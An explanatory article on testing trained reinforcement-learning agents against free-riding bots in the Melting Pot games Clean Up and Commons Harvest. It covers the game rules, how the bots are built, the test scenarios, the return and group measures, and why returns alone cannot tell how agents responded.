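# Testing trained cooperators against free-riding bots in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

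## Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the two games

Clean Up and Commons Harvest are two small video games that researchers use to study cooperation among artificial agents. In both, a handful of players walk around a map and score a point for every apple they eat. In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, a job that scores nothing. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only where the players have left other apples uneaten. Both games belong to Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games and tests from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of the collection, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second, larger one. More recently, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests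 large language models on new variants of both games, with rules that the players have to discover.

Each game is a gridworld, a board of square cells. On each time step, every player chooses to move, turn or fire a beam. A player sees only an 11-by-11 window of cells, which extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. In one published port, the Clean Up board has 21 by 30 cells, so a player sees at most about a fifth of it at a time.

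Most of the players are programs that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. An agent starts out acting at random, and nobody gives it the rules of the game. Whenever reward follows an action, the learning algorithm makes that action a little more likely in similar circumstances. Over very many rounds, the agent develops a policy, which is a rule that turns what it sees into what it does. Leibo and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, with the board resetting after each episode.

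What makes these two games interesting is that each is a social dilemma: a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give a definition that fits games played over many steps. Sort the possible policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when ℓ of the N players cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

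- Everyone cooperating pays better than everyone defecting: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
- A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when many others cooperate (greed), or when few do (fear), or in both cases.

Hughes and colleagues measured these payoffs by experiment, because they can't be worked out on paper for a game with moving players and growing apples. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage cleaning. In their version of Commons Harvest, they forced restraint on some agents by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. They then let the agents learn under these conditions and plotted the payoffs for each number of cooperators. Both games met the definition. Both are also *intertemporal*, meaning that defecting is the best choice over a short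 enough horizon and the damage comes later.

### Two ways to ride free

A free-rider takes a benefit without contributing to it. The reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, is that if others produce the good, I will have it without helping, and if they don't, my help won't bring it about. Either way I am better off not helping, but if enough people reason like this, nobody gets the good.

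The encyclopedia separates cases where people must contribute something from cases where they must hold back. Clean Up is the first kind. Its clean river is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, and the free-rider is the player who never cleans. Commons Harvest is the second kind. Its players harvest from a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with each unit taken, and the free-rider is the player who harvests without restraint.

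Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe the second kind of problem in terms of stock and flow. The apples on the board are the stock, and the new apples are the flow, which depends on the size of the stock. Whoever eats an apple keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the loss of future apples. An agent that foresaw the depletion could not prevent it by restraining itself, because the others would go on eating.

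The encyclopedia counts over-harvesting, the "tragedy of the commons", as a free-rider problem because the good at stake is lasting access to the resource, and each user has an incentive not to do their part in preserving it. The term may sound odd when every player strips the trees, since nobody benefits from anyone else's restraint. It clearly fits a mixed group, where the greedy player eats apples that exist only because somebody else left nearby apples unpicked.

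### Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven players share a board with an orchard and a river. A player gets a reward of +1 for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Past a certain level of pollution, they stop growing. Players can remove a little pollution with a cleaning beam, but its range is short, so they must leave the orchard and walk to the river to use it. Cleaning earns no reward itself, but it helps apples grow later, which the cleaner and all the other players can eat.

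In Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as the river becomes more polluted. Both Melting Pot papers mistakenly describe the apples as growing "at a rate inversely related to the cleanliness of a nearby river", which would mean that they grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. The rest of the same passage has growth dropping to zero when pollution is high, and Hughes and colleagues, who built the game, have the growth rate fall linearly as waste accumulates.

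The documentation for meltingpot-pz's *Clean Up*, a third-party port, lists the default values. An empty apple site has at most a 0.05 chance per step of producing an apple. The depletion threshold is 0.4, so apples stop growing once two-fifths of the river is dirty. With a linear decline, the chance is 0.025 per step when one-fifth of the river is dirty. After the first 50 steps, each step has a 0.5 chance of turning one clean patch of river dirty. In the original game by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts with waste just beyond the saturation point, so no apples grow until a player cleans some of the river.

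According to Agapiou and colleagues, two players cleaning the river at the same time are enough for the best rate of apple growth, which leaves the other five free to eat. Each player does best by staying in the orchard while two others clean for the whole episode, so the players' interests conflict over who cleans and for how long.

The river's condition in Clean Up is a public good, but an apple that one player eats is gone for the rest. A free-rider therefore does more harm than a missing cleaner would, because it eats apples while the cleaners are still walking back from the river. Cleaners with free-riders around them have to raise apple growth enough that some apples are left when they arrive.

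Players can act on each other directly only with a second beam, the zap, which removes any player it hits from the game for 50 steps. A zapped free-rider can't eat during that time, but a zapped cleaner can't clean either, and the player who fires loses time it could have spent eating or cleaning. The original game had five players and a milder beam, which fined its target but left it on the board. Hughes and colleagues used that game to study agents that dislike unequal rewards.

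In Clean Up, the orchard collapses if nobody cleans the river, meaning that apples stop growing until someone starts cleaning it again. A single determined cleaner can start to reverse the collapse.

### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest has no river to clean. Apples grow in patches, and each is worth +1. An eaten apple may grow back in the same cell, with a probability that depends on how many uneaten apples lie within a straight-line distance of 2, a neighbourhood of twelve cells. Both Melting Pot papers give the same probabilities. The last column shows the average wait for regrowth, which is 1/*p* steps if the probability per step is *p* and the number of uneaten apples nearby doesn't change.

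| Apples within distance 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Going from three neighbours to two makes the average wait for an apple to regrow five times longer, and going from two to one makes it five times longer again. With one neighbour, the average wait is 1,000 steps, which is a whole episode in the first Melting Pot, and the apple has a 37% chance of not growing back in that time.

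In a two-by-two patch of four apples with nothing else nearby, a single missing apple grows back in about 40 steps. A patient player could eat one apple each time it returned, some 25 times in 1,000 steps, and finish the other three just before the end, for a total of about 29, compared with four for a player who strips the patch at once. Regrowth is slower when more apples are missing. With two missing, each has two neighbours left, and the first to return takes about 100 steps. With three missing, it takes about 330. A patch reduced to one apple therefore needs roughly 470 steps to fill up again (330 + 100 + 40). If the last apple is eaten, the patch collapses, meaning that nothing grows back for the rest of the episode because no apple is left within range to seed it.

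A player alone on the board has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode. When there is a second player, eating the apple earns one point immediately, while leaving it earns a share in a patch that will take half an episode to recover, and only if the other player leaves it too. As Agapiou and colleagues point out, each player then has an incentive to eat the apple before someone else does.

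Learning agents behave much as this argument predicts. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. When they put a group of self-interested learners on a larger map, the agents became so quick at finding apples that midway through training they were stripping the map bare by about step 500 of each episode. At that low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

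Melting Pot has three maps, which differ in how easily a player can keep others away from the apples.

- **Open.** Anyone can reach any patch. To preserve one, every player near it has to hold back, or somebody has to drive the greedy ones off.
- **Closed.** The apples lie in rooms with a single entrance. One player with a zap can hold the entrance, and once the others are out, harvesting is that player's private problem, which agents find much easier to learn.
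- **Partnership.** The apples again lie behind walls, but there are two entrances. Two players have to hold one each, and each must trust the other both to guard its side and not to overeat. A player zapped out of the apple-growing region reappears outside it and has to get past a defender to return.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of these games, keeps all three maps and the contrast between one and two entrances per room. The walls matter because excluding other players is one way out of the dilemma, though Perolat and colleagues found that it raises inequality.

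Agapiou and colleagues trace the regrowth rule to 2010 work by Janssen and colleagues. That work was part of a line of behavioural research in which people moved avatars around a screen to collect a shared resource and were paid for what they collected. In some of those experiments, participants could pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues later adapted the game for reinforcement learning and replaced the fine with a time-out beam that removed its target for 25 steps, because they thought a punishment should have an effect inside the game and not just on the score.

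The details have kept changing since then. Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment with twelve agents, the 2021 Open map took sixteen players, and the current default is seven. The port's page, meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, lists a zap that removes a player for only 4 steps. For the Open map, it also gives the chance of regrowth with one neighbour as 0.0025 instead of 0.001, which cuts the average wait from 1,000 steps to 400. Neither change affects the logic of the last apple. But a 4-step removal is a much weaker deterrent than a 25-step one, and results from different versions should not be compared without checking which numbers each used.

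### How agents learn to play

Researchers usually train agents for these games in self-play, where all the players come from the same group and learn together. What the agents learn depends heavily on how rewards are assigned. In self-interested training, each agent is rewarded for the apples it eats. In prosocial training, every agent receives the group's average reward, so in a seven-player game, an apple eaten by any player gives every player one-seventh of a point.

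During prosocial training, agents no longer face the dilemma. An agent that cleans the river is rewarded when the other six eat apples, and it gains nothing by beating a teammate to the last apple of a patch. But because its reward now depends mostly on what others do, it has a hard time learning which of its own actions helped, and some agents turn lazy because they are rewarded anyway. In Clean Up, the benefits still outweighed these problems. Leibo and colleagues found that only their prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random, while the self-interested agents never got the orchard working.

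Self-play, however, adapts an agent only to the habits of its own group, and a group of prosocial learners is unlikely to produce a committed free-rider for its members to practise against. In two other Melting Pot games, Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents matched self-interested ones in training but fell to near-random scores among unfamiliar players. They attributed this to the agents having learned only how to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation by defectors.

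## Placing free-riding bots among trained agents

Self-play rarely produces a committed free-rider, so evaluators have to add one. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues call the game world without its players (the map, objects and rules) the *substrate*, and the bots that evaluators add the *background population*. Together they make a *scenario*, which researchers may use for testing but never for training. The agents under test, called *focal agents*, have had unlimited practice on the substrate but none with the bots.

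Focal agents do not learn during a test. Their policies are fixed, so they can't try a response, find that it increases their reward, and use it more often. They can still react to other players, because a policy in Melting Pot takes in everything the agent has seen and done since the episode began, and the agents' neural networks include a memory for this purpose. An agent could clean the river for 200 steps, see that three players have never left the orchard, and switch to eating or to zapping them, but only if training has already produced a policy that switches.

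Bots with fixed policies are mathematically part of the environment. When they fill three of the seven places in Clean Up, the other four agents are playing a four-player game with three moving objects that eat apples.

When focal agents outnumber the bots, the scenario is in *resident mode*. It usually tests whether agents that learned to cooperate together keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. When the bots outnumber the focal agents, the scenario is in *visitor mode*, and the focal agents often do best by working out what the majority does and fitting in.

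The way evaluators pick the focal agents also affects the result. They fill each focal place by drawing an agent at random from the trained group, and they can draw the same one more than once. Suppose two agents in a Clean Up group always clean and the other five always eat. If the evaluators draw four agents, there is a 26% chance that none of them is a cleaner, and the orchard then collapses because of the draw, not the free-riders. Even with no bots, seven agents drawn this way would lack a cleaner in about 9% of episodes. Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalise groups whose members each know only one job. Their 2021 suite also had a *universalization* test that helps diagnose the problem. It has no bots, and copies of a single agent fill every place, so an agent that can only eat or only clean does badly.

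### The return and the score

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal agents in an episode:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all N players, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot. There are m focal agents, and E[Rᵢ] is the expected total reward of player i, averaged over the random draws of agents and bots. In Clean Up with three free-riders, N is 7 and m is 4. If the focal agents eat 30, 40, 50 and 60 apples while each bot eats 150, the focal per-capita return is 45. The bots' 450 apples don't count, and the focal agents could behave very differently and still have a return of 45.

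Returns vary widely between scenarios, so both Melting Pot papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are the returns of the worst and best agents in that scenario. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random. The best is usually an *exploiter*, a self-interested agent that trains directly on the test scenario with its bots, so its return is a rough upper bound on what is achievable.

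This upper bound fails in Clean Up's free-rider scenario. Agapiou and colleagues list this scenario among those where the exploiter did no better than random, and they warn that rescaled scores look artificially high in such cases. Leibo and colleagues had already seen exploiters do poorly in Clean Up and on the Open map of Commons Harvest, which they blamed on selfishness. Training against the three free-riders doesn't remove the dilemma among the other four players, each of whom still prefers that someone else clean. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters who share their rewards might make a better upper bound.

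Outside researchers went through the same procedure in a 2023 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, entrants submitted one trained population per substrate. The organisers then computed its focal per-capita return in every scenario for that substrate and normalised the results.

### How the bots are made

Leibo and colleagues also train the bots with reinforcement learning, to save labour. They compare building a new test environment by hand to designing a new computer game. Training a new set of players instead turns an existing game into a new test.

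A designer chooses a behaviour for the bot and adds rewards for events that go with it. The game software signals events such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the signal can depend on who was involved and where it happened. A bot that trains on these signals has a much easier task than a focal agent, which must learn from the image it sees and the apples it eats. The bot receives the extra rewards only during training, and in the test it runs the policy it learned.

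Self-interested agents trained on the Open map of Commons Harvest over-harvest, as Agapiou and colleagues note, so the designers did not have to reward greed. They still had to control how readily the bots zap.

The designers made *pacifists* by deducting reward every time a bot fired its zap in training. These bots learned never to fire and went on stripping patches. The designers rewarded the zapping bots only for apples, but trained them beside others that were rewarded for zapping. The zapping bots became quick to shoot at anyone nearby and good at dodging, but they had no reason to zap for its own sake, as a bot rewarded for zapping might.

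The same technique can produce behaviour that looks more sophisticated than it is. For the Partnership map, Leibo and colleagues wanted bots that would guard one entrance and share a room peacefully, but the best learning agents of the time had great difficulty learning this kind of trust, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots came to treat the line as a wall, defended their own half and harvested it sustainably. They would seem trustworthy to a partner, although they had learned only to stay on their side.

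Some behaviour depends on what the other players are doing, and it is hard to get it from a single reward. A bot that cleans only while others clean is an example. For these cases the designers built *puppets*, in two stages:

1. They train one network to pursue several goals, each tied to an event in the game. The current goal is an extra input to the network. It changes at random intervals, and the bot earns reward for following whichever goal is active.
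2. They write a short program that chooses the goal during the test, using rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour".

The bot's movements are therefore learned, while its decision to cooperate or not is set by a few lines of code. A focal agent can get a reciprocating puppet to clean by meeting the condition in that code. But it can't teach a free-rider to cooperate, even by zapping it, because the bots don't learn during the test either, and a zapped free-rider behaves the same way when it returns.

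The bots also have to handle focal agents that did not exist when the bots were trained. The designers therefore included some training partners that were likely to develop the habits of future focal agents, and usually left these partners out of the finished scenario.

The last step is quality control. The designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which a candidate bot plays with other fixed bots, some of which it trained with and some of which it didn't. They reject the candidate if it doesn't bring about the event it was trained to bring about. These checks can establish that a free-rider eats and never cleans when it plays with other bots. They are weaker evidence about what it will do when focal agents zap it repeatedly or when no apples are left.

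The software has also contained mistakes. According to the project's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, puppets in early versions shared their internal state, so bots that should have been independent were not. Release 2.3.0, in June 2024, added the scenarios from the 2023 contest, but one of the Clean Up scenarios mistakenly used a "nice" version of a turn-taking bot instead of the ordinary one. Release 2.4.0 corrected the error.

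### The scenarios

Google DeepMind's project page reports more than 50 substrates and over 256 test scenarios. The table lists the scenarios from the 2022 suite that involve free-riders, along with the ones most similar to them. Scenario numbers start at zero.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up 0 | 3 | 4 | Altruists: clean most of the time and rarely eat |
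| Clean Up 1 | 4 | 3 | Free-riders: eat and never clean |
| Clean Up 2 | 3 | 4 | Turn-takers: clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and so on |
| Clean Up 3 | 3 | 4 | Turn-takers that begin by eating |
| Clean Up 4 | 6 | 1 | Reciprocator: cleans when at least two others do |
| Clean Up 5 | 5 | 2 | Suspicious reciprocators: clean when at least three others do |
| Clean Up 6 | 6 | 1 | One suspicious reciprocator |
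| Clean Up 7 | 2 | 5 | Five suspicious reciprocators |
| Clean Up 8 | 6 | 1 | "Nice" reciprocator: like Clean Up 4, but cleans for the first 200 steps regardless |
| Commons Harvest Open 0 | 5 | 2 | Over-harvest and zap |
| Commons Harvest Open 1 | 5 | 2 | Over-harvest and never zap |
| Commons Harvest Closed 0 | 2 | 5 | Over-harvest and never zap |
| Commons Harvest Closed 1 | 5 | 2 | Over-harvest and never zap |
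| Commons Harvest Closed 2 | 2 | 5 | Zap, but harvest sustainably |
| Commons Harvest Closed 3 | 5 | 2 | Zap, but harvest sustainably |
| Commons Harvest Partnership 4 | 2 | 5 | Over-harvest and never zap |

Clean Up 1 is the clearest free-rider test, and the other Clean Up scenarios make its results easier to interpret. An agent that always cleans might do reasonably well among free-riders. Among altruists its cleaning would be unnecessary, since the four bots already clean the river and leave most of the apples to the visiting agents.

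The turn-takers that eat first look exactly like free-riders for 200 steps, which makes them a useful comparison. A focal agent that gives up on them for good will miss the cleaning that follows. Leibo and colleagues designed the scenario with this kind of policy in mind. Game theorists call it a *grim trigger*, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Agapiou and colleagues also warn that focal agents might be so busy punishing that they collect few apples. With true free-riders, however, it is hopeless to wait for the bots to take their turn.

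Reciprocators free-ride only if too few of the other players clean. Agapiou and colleagues say that the visitors in Clean Up 7 can get five reciprocators to start cleaning by cleaning once themselves, "with at least three individuals", and can then safely free-ride. That can't be right as written, because there are only two visitors.

In Commons Harvest, the two Open scenarios have the same numbers of focal agents and bots but differ in whether the bots zap. In both, the focal agents have to restrain themselves and also keep the bots from emptying too many patches. Pacifist bots, which never zap, should be easier to drive off. If the focal agents lose the apples to pacifists as well, the bots' zapping can't be the explanation.

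Choosing free-riding bots takes more care on the Closed map, where only the pacifist bots over-harvest. The zapping bots compete for the rooms but harvest sustainably once they hold one, so they are poor examples of free-riders.

### The 2021 and 2022 suites

Many of these scenarios have counterparts in the 2021 suite with similar names and different contents.

| | 2021 suite | 2022 suite |
|---|---|---|
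| Players in Commons Harvest Open | 16 | 7 |
| Bots in Commons Harvest Open | 2 or 6, all zapping | 2, either zapping or pacifist |
| Bots in Commons Harvest Closed | Zapping and mostly sustainable | Zapping and sustainable, or pacifist and over-harvesting |
| Zapping bots in Commons Harvest Partnership | Over-harvest | Harvest sustainably |
| Length of a turn in Clean Up | 250 steps | 200 steps |
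| Other cleaners that a reciprocator needs | 1, or 2 if suspicious | 2, or 3 if suspicious |
| Training runs per algorithm on each game | 1 | 3 |

The changes between the 2021 and 2022 versions are large enough to reverse a result. A focal group with one reliable cleaner would get help from the ordinary reciprocator of 2021, but not from its 2022 successor. On the Open map, over-harvesting bots used to make up an eighth or three-eighths of the players, and now they make up two-sevenths. The labels are also misleading, because Commons Harvest Closed 0 referred to sustainable zapping bots in 2021 but now refers to greedy pacifists.

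The scoring scale also changed, because exploiters define its top in many scenarios and the researchers trained new ones for the new bots. They changed the learning algorithms too. In 2021, an algorithm called V-MPO had the best average score across the suite, and a simple baseline came last of three. In 2022, the baseline came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had given it a component that V-MPO already had, which keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale.

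Scores from the two suites therefore can't go into the same table or average, and any reported score needs a version number. The old tests are also hard to rerun on the current software, because release 2.0.0 replaced every scenario, bot and substrate of the first version.

### Conduct that training never shaped

A free-riding bot is informative because it can put agents in a situation that training has not prepared them for. Reward changes a policy in the situations an agent encounters, and in others similar enough for the network to treat them alike. In a Clean Up group that has settled into a routine where somebody is always at the river, the members see a fairly clean river in episode after episode. If they suddenly face a filthy one, with three players loitering in the orchard, the network will still output an action, but that action will be a by-product of what the agent learned elsewhere,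 because no reward has ever favoured it over the alternatives.

Game theorists say a situation is *on the equilibrium path* if it arises when all the players follow their strategies, and off the path otherwise. A strategy specifies what to do in both kinds of situation, but repeated play gives the players evidence only about those on the path.

This is the idea behind *self-confirming equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require beliefs to be correct only along the equilibrium path. If such an equilibrium repeats, players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, so mistakes about off-path play can last indefinitely. Suppose everyone in Clean Up does a share of the cleaning because each player expects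 the others to quit for good if anybody shirks. Nobody shirks, so nobody finds out whether the others would quit. If they would in fact carry on, a false belief sustains the cooperation. It is hard to say in general when such mistakes affect the outcome. Levine and Fudenberg stated conditions under which the outcome would match that of a Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved that theorem with a counterexample.

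Trained agents fit the theory only loosely. They have no explicit beliefs about each other. The closest equivalent is the network's estimate of future reward, which is learned from the situations the agent has visited. Their actions are also partly random during training, so they constantly stray slightly from the path. But a cleaner that pauses for a few steps gives its teammates little experience of a player that stays in the orchard for the whole episode, let alone three such players at once.

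Leibo and colleagues accept that, for agents trained by self-play to do well in a scenario, self-play should already have explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. A bad result against free-riders may therefore reflect what the agents met in training more than any general weakness in how they cooperate. Luck may also contribute to a good result, if an untrained reaction happens to suit the situation.

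### Defectors early in training

An agent that ends up cooperating may well have spent a long time among free-riders during training, so it seems wrong to say that it has never met one. Agents don't begin as cooperators, and many learn to grab apples long before they learn anything more useful to the group. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained were stripping the map of apples midway through training.

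The objection is correct for some agents. Self-interested agents on the Open map are still over-harvesting when training ends, so greedy neighbours are on their equilibrium path. Agents on the Closed map learn during training to shoot intruders coming down the corridor, so a greedy bot that intrudes is on their equilibrium path too. The off-path argument applies to groups that have given up free-riding, such as prosocial agents that have learned to keep the river clean.

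Even in those groups, early experience prepares an agent poorly for the test. All the agents start out incompetent, so an agent can learn what to do when nobody cleans and there is hardly anything to eat. The test places it with three free-riders and agents that know how to run the orchard, a mixture that may occur only briefly during training.

Prosocial training has a further problem, which more encounters with free-riders would not fix. A prosocial cleaner gets the same reward for an apple eaten by a free-rider as for one eaten by anyone else. It gains nothing by guarding apples or zapping the free-rider, and would lose reward if fewer apples got eaten as a result. It would therefore learn to leave free-riders alone, which is correct under its training reward. In the test, the free-riders' apples no longer count towards the score, but the cleaner still uses the policy it learned when they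 did.

Even if an agent learned a good response to free-riding early on, it could still forget it. A network uses largely the same weights for every situation, and training keeps adjusting them to fit new experience. In Melting Pot, that experience comes from agents running on regularly refreshed copies of the current policies. Once the group stops free-riding, the training data no longer includes it, and later adjustments can overwrite the response without reducing the agent's reward.

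The closest evidence comes from Agapiou and colleagues, who saved copies of the focal agents at intervals during training and ran each copy through the test scenarios. They plotted the returns against training time, next to the returns from self-play. If the agents were forgetting a learned response to free-riders, their returns among free-riders should rise and then fall while self-play returns hold steady or keep climbing. But agents that never learned such a response could produce the same curve by adapting too closely to each other's habits. Average returns also don't show which actions changed.

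Using early copies of the agents as the bots would better separate the two explanations, because the finished agents trained alongside these policies and would not be meeting them for the first time. If agents from midway through training coped with the greedy early copies and the finished agents did not, that would be strong evidence of forgetting. Agapiou and colleagues use bots from an earlier point in training in some of their cooking games, to play a half-trained chef. None of the scenarios they describe for Clean Up or Commons Harvest does this, so how much the agents forget in these two games is still unknown.

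## The possible responses and how to tell them apart

Trained agents that find themselves among free-riders can respond in roughly three ways.

- **Keep contributing.** They go on cleaning the river, or go on leaving enough apples for a patch to regrow, about as much as they would without the free-riders.
- **Sanction or exclude.** They zap the free-riders or keep them away from the apples. A sanction lowers another player's payoff because of what that player did, while exclusion keeps a player out whatever it did. An agent that guards a room on the Closed map and shoots everyone who enters is excluding others, but it isn't sanctioning free-riding, because it would shoot a restrained harvester too.
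- **Take more in turn.** They clean less and eat more, or they strip patches that they would otherwise have spared.

Members of the same group can respond differently, and one agent can show all of these responses in a single episode. For example, it might clean for 300 steps, zap a bot twice and then stay in the orchard until the episode ends.

Collapse, when the apples stop growing, can follow from any of the three responses, so it is an outcome rather than a fourth response. On the Open map of Commons Harvest, five agents can spare the last apple of every patch and still lose the patches, because two bots eat what they leave. In Clean Up, agents that chase free-riders around the orchard are away from the river, and a cleaner they hit by mistake is gone for 50 steps. Agents that respond by taking more use up the apples or neglect the river themselves. The orchard can also collapse without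 any change in behavior, if the agents were already over-harvesting or if the draw for the focal places left out the group's only cleaner. A thriving orchard doesn't show how the agents responded either, since two diligent cleaners can make up for two that have quit.

### The same return from different conduct

Evaluators can't identify the response from the focal per-capita return either. In an invented example, seven cooperators in Clean Up earn 100 apples each, or 700 in all. Evaluators then replace three of them with free-riding bots.

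In case A, the four remaining focal agents keep cleaning. With fewer cleaners than before, only 560 apples grow. The bots stay in the orchard throughout and eat 120 apples each, which leaves 200 for the focal agents, or 50 each.

In case B, the four mostly stop cleaning and compete for apples in the orchard. Only 350 apples grow, and each of the seven players gets 50.

The focal per-capita return is 50 in both cases, half of what the agents earned together. But in case A the bots are free-riding on the agents' work, while in case B the agents have started free-riding too.

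In this example, the bots' returns distinguish the cases, at 120 apples against 50. Leibo and colleagues propose the bots' average return as a secondary measure, because harm to the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect people. This measure doesn't always identify the response, though. Suppose that in case C the four agents neglect the river because they spend their time shooting at the bots. Again 350 apples grow, and the bots lose as much eating time to being zapped as the agents lose to chasing them, so everybody gets 50. All seven returns are the same as in case B, where the agents copied the free-riders instead of punishing them.

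Some versions of the game make returns even harder to interpret. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses one in which each firing of the cleaning beam subtracts a point from the agent's return, so an agent that eats 100 apples and fires the beam 50 times has the same return as one that eats 50 apples and never cleans.

### Counting what the agents do

Evaluators have to record actions to separate these cases. The amount of pollution an agent removes is a better measure of its cleaning than the number of shots it fires, because an agent can fire at clean water.

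The distribution of the work matters as well as the amount. In their tests of five-member teams of language-model agents, Guo and colleagues calculate an *effective number of cleaners*:

effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of all the pollution that the team removes. If four agents do a quarter of the work each, the result is 4. If one does 70% and the other three do 10% each, it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. The formula uses only shares, so four agents that barely clean also get a 4 if they clean equal amounts.

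For that reason, the number of agents cleaning is useful only alongside total cleaning. Guo and colleagues found that this number fell from trial to trial for nearly every model they tested. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns stayed high, so fewer agents were doing about the same amount of cleaning. In teams of four other models, total cleaning and returns both fell, which suggests free-riding.

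Melting Pot's event signals can identify both the player who fired a zap and the player it hit, so evaluators can count zaps at free-riders separately from zaps at others. They also need to compare the free-riders' share of zaps with the share expected by chance. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riders, three of each focal agent's six possible targets are bots, so an agent that picks targets at random will hit a free-rider half the time. With two bots on the Open map, it will hit one a third of the time.

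Even a share well above chance doesn't prove that an agent is sanctioning free-riders. Free-riders spend the whole episode near the apples, so an agent that zaps its nearest rival for an apple will also hit mostly free-riders. A better test counts only players that are eating in the orchard, and compares how often the agent zaps a free-rider with how often it zaps a teammate just back from the river. An agent that zaps only to get apples should zap both at similar rates.

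In Commons Harvest, evaluators can measure restraint by recording how many apples remain in a patch when an agent moves on, and how often an agent eats the last apple in a patch when it could reach it. The raw number of last apples eaten is less informative, because greedy bots may get to most of them first, and the focal agents would then look restrained only because they had few chances to eat one.

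The number of surviving patches measures the outcome for the whole board. Guo and colleagues use a simpler measure, *orchard lifetime*, the step at which somebody eats the last apple. But orchard lifetime is the same whether one patch out of six lasts until the end of the episode or all six do. Counting the patches every 100 steps or so would show the difference, and whether the focal agents started to over-harvest before the patches disappeared or only afterwards.

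### Runs with and without the bots

Evaluators need paired runs, in which the same agents play with and without the bots, to tell from these counts whether the free-riders changed anything. For example, an agent that removes 100 units of pollution alongside the bots has cut its cleaning in half if it normally removes 200.

Comparing a free-rider test with an episode of seven cooperators changes two things at once, because replacing three cooperators with bots adds free-riders and also removes three players that help to clean. If the four focal agents clean more in the test, they may not be reacting to the free-riders. They may simply clean whenever they see dirt, and the river is dirtier with fewer players cleaning it.

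A third run with three players that stand still would help. The four agents would again have to do all the cleaning, but nobody would be taking their apples. If they cleaned as much beside free-riders as beside idle players, the free-riding itself would have made little difference to their cleaning. None of the 2022 Clean Up scenarios has idle bots, so evaluators would have to add them.

Starting both runs from the same random seed gives them the same initial conditions, but they diverge as soon as one player acts differently. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators have to average over many episodes.

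Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, first in a team of five copies and then in a team with four other models, using the same seeds. Its return fell in the mixed team in both games, but it responded differently in each. It kept cleaning in the cleaning game while two of the other models almost stopped, but in the harvesting game it stopped leaving apples to regrow. The researchers could tell these responses apart from its share of the cleaning and the notes it wrote for itself during play. They used only three seeds per game, and the other models were also adapting, so the comparison is less controlled than one with fixed bots.

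### Measures of the whole group

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members' interests conflict, so they use four, each averaged over episodes. In the formulas below, N is the number of players, T is the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ is player i's total reward.

- **Efficiency** is the group's total return per step: U = Σ Rᵢ / T.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σ Rᵢ).
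- **Sustainability** is the average time at which players collect their rewards: S = (1/N) Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step at which player i is rewarded.
- **Peace** is the average number of players in the game at any moment: P = (NT − steps that players spend in time-out) / T.

With 1,000-step episodes, efficiency is 0.56 in case A of the invented example and 0.35 in case B. Total return is thus a good guide to how well the group is doing in Clean Up. Melting Pot also includes zero-sum games, where total return is always zero, so Agapiou and colleagues did not make it the main measure.

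Equality gives the opposite ranking. In case A, each of the three bots eats 70 more apples than each of the four agents, which makes 12 unequal pairs. The formula counts every pair twice, so the sum of the differences is 2 × 12 × 70 = 1,680, and equality is 1 − 1,680 / (2 × 7 × 560), or 0.79. In case B everyone gets 50, so equality is 1, the maximum. High equality therefore indicates cooperation only if efficiency is also high.

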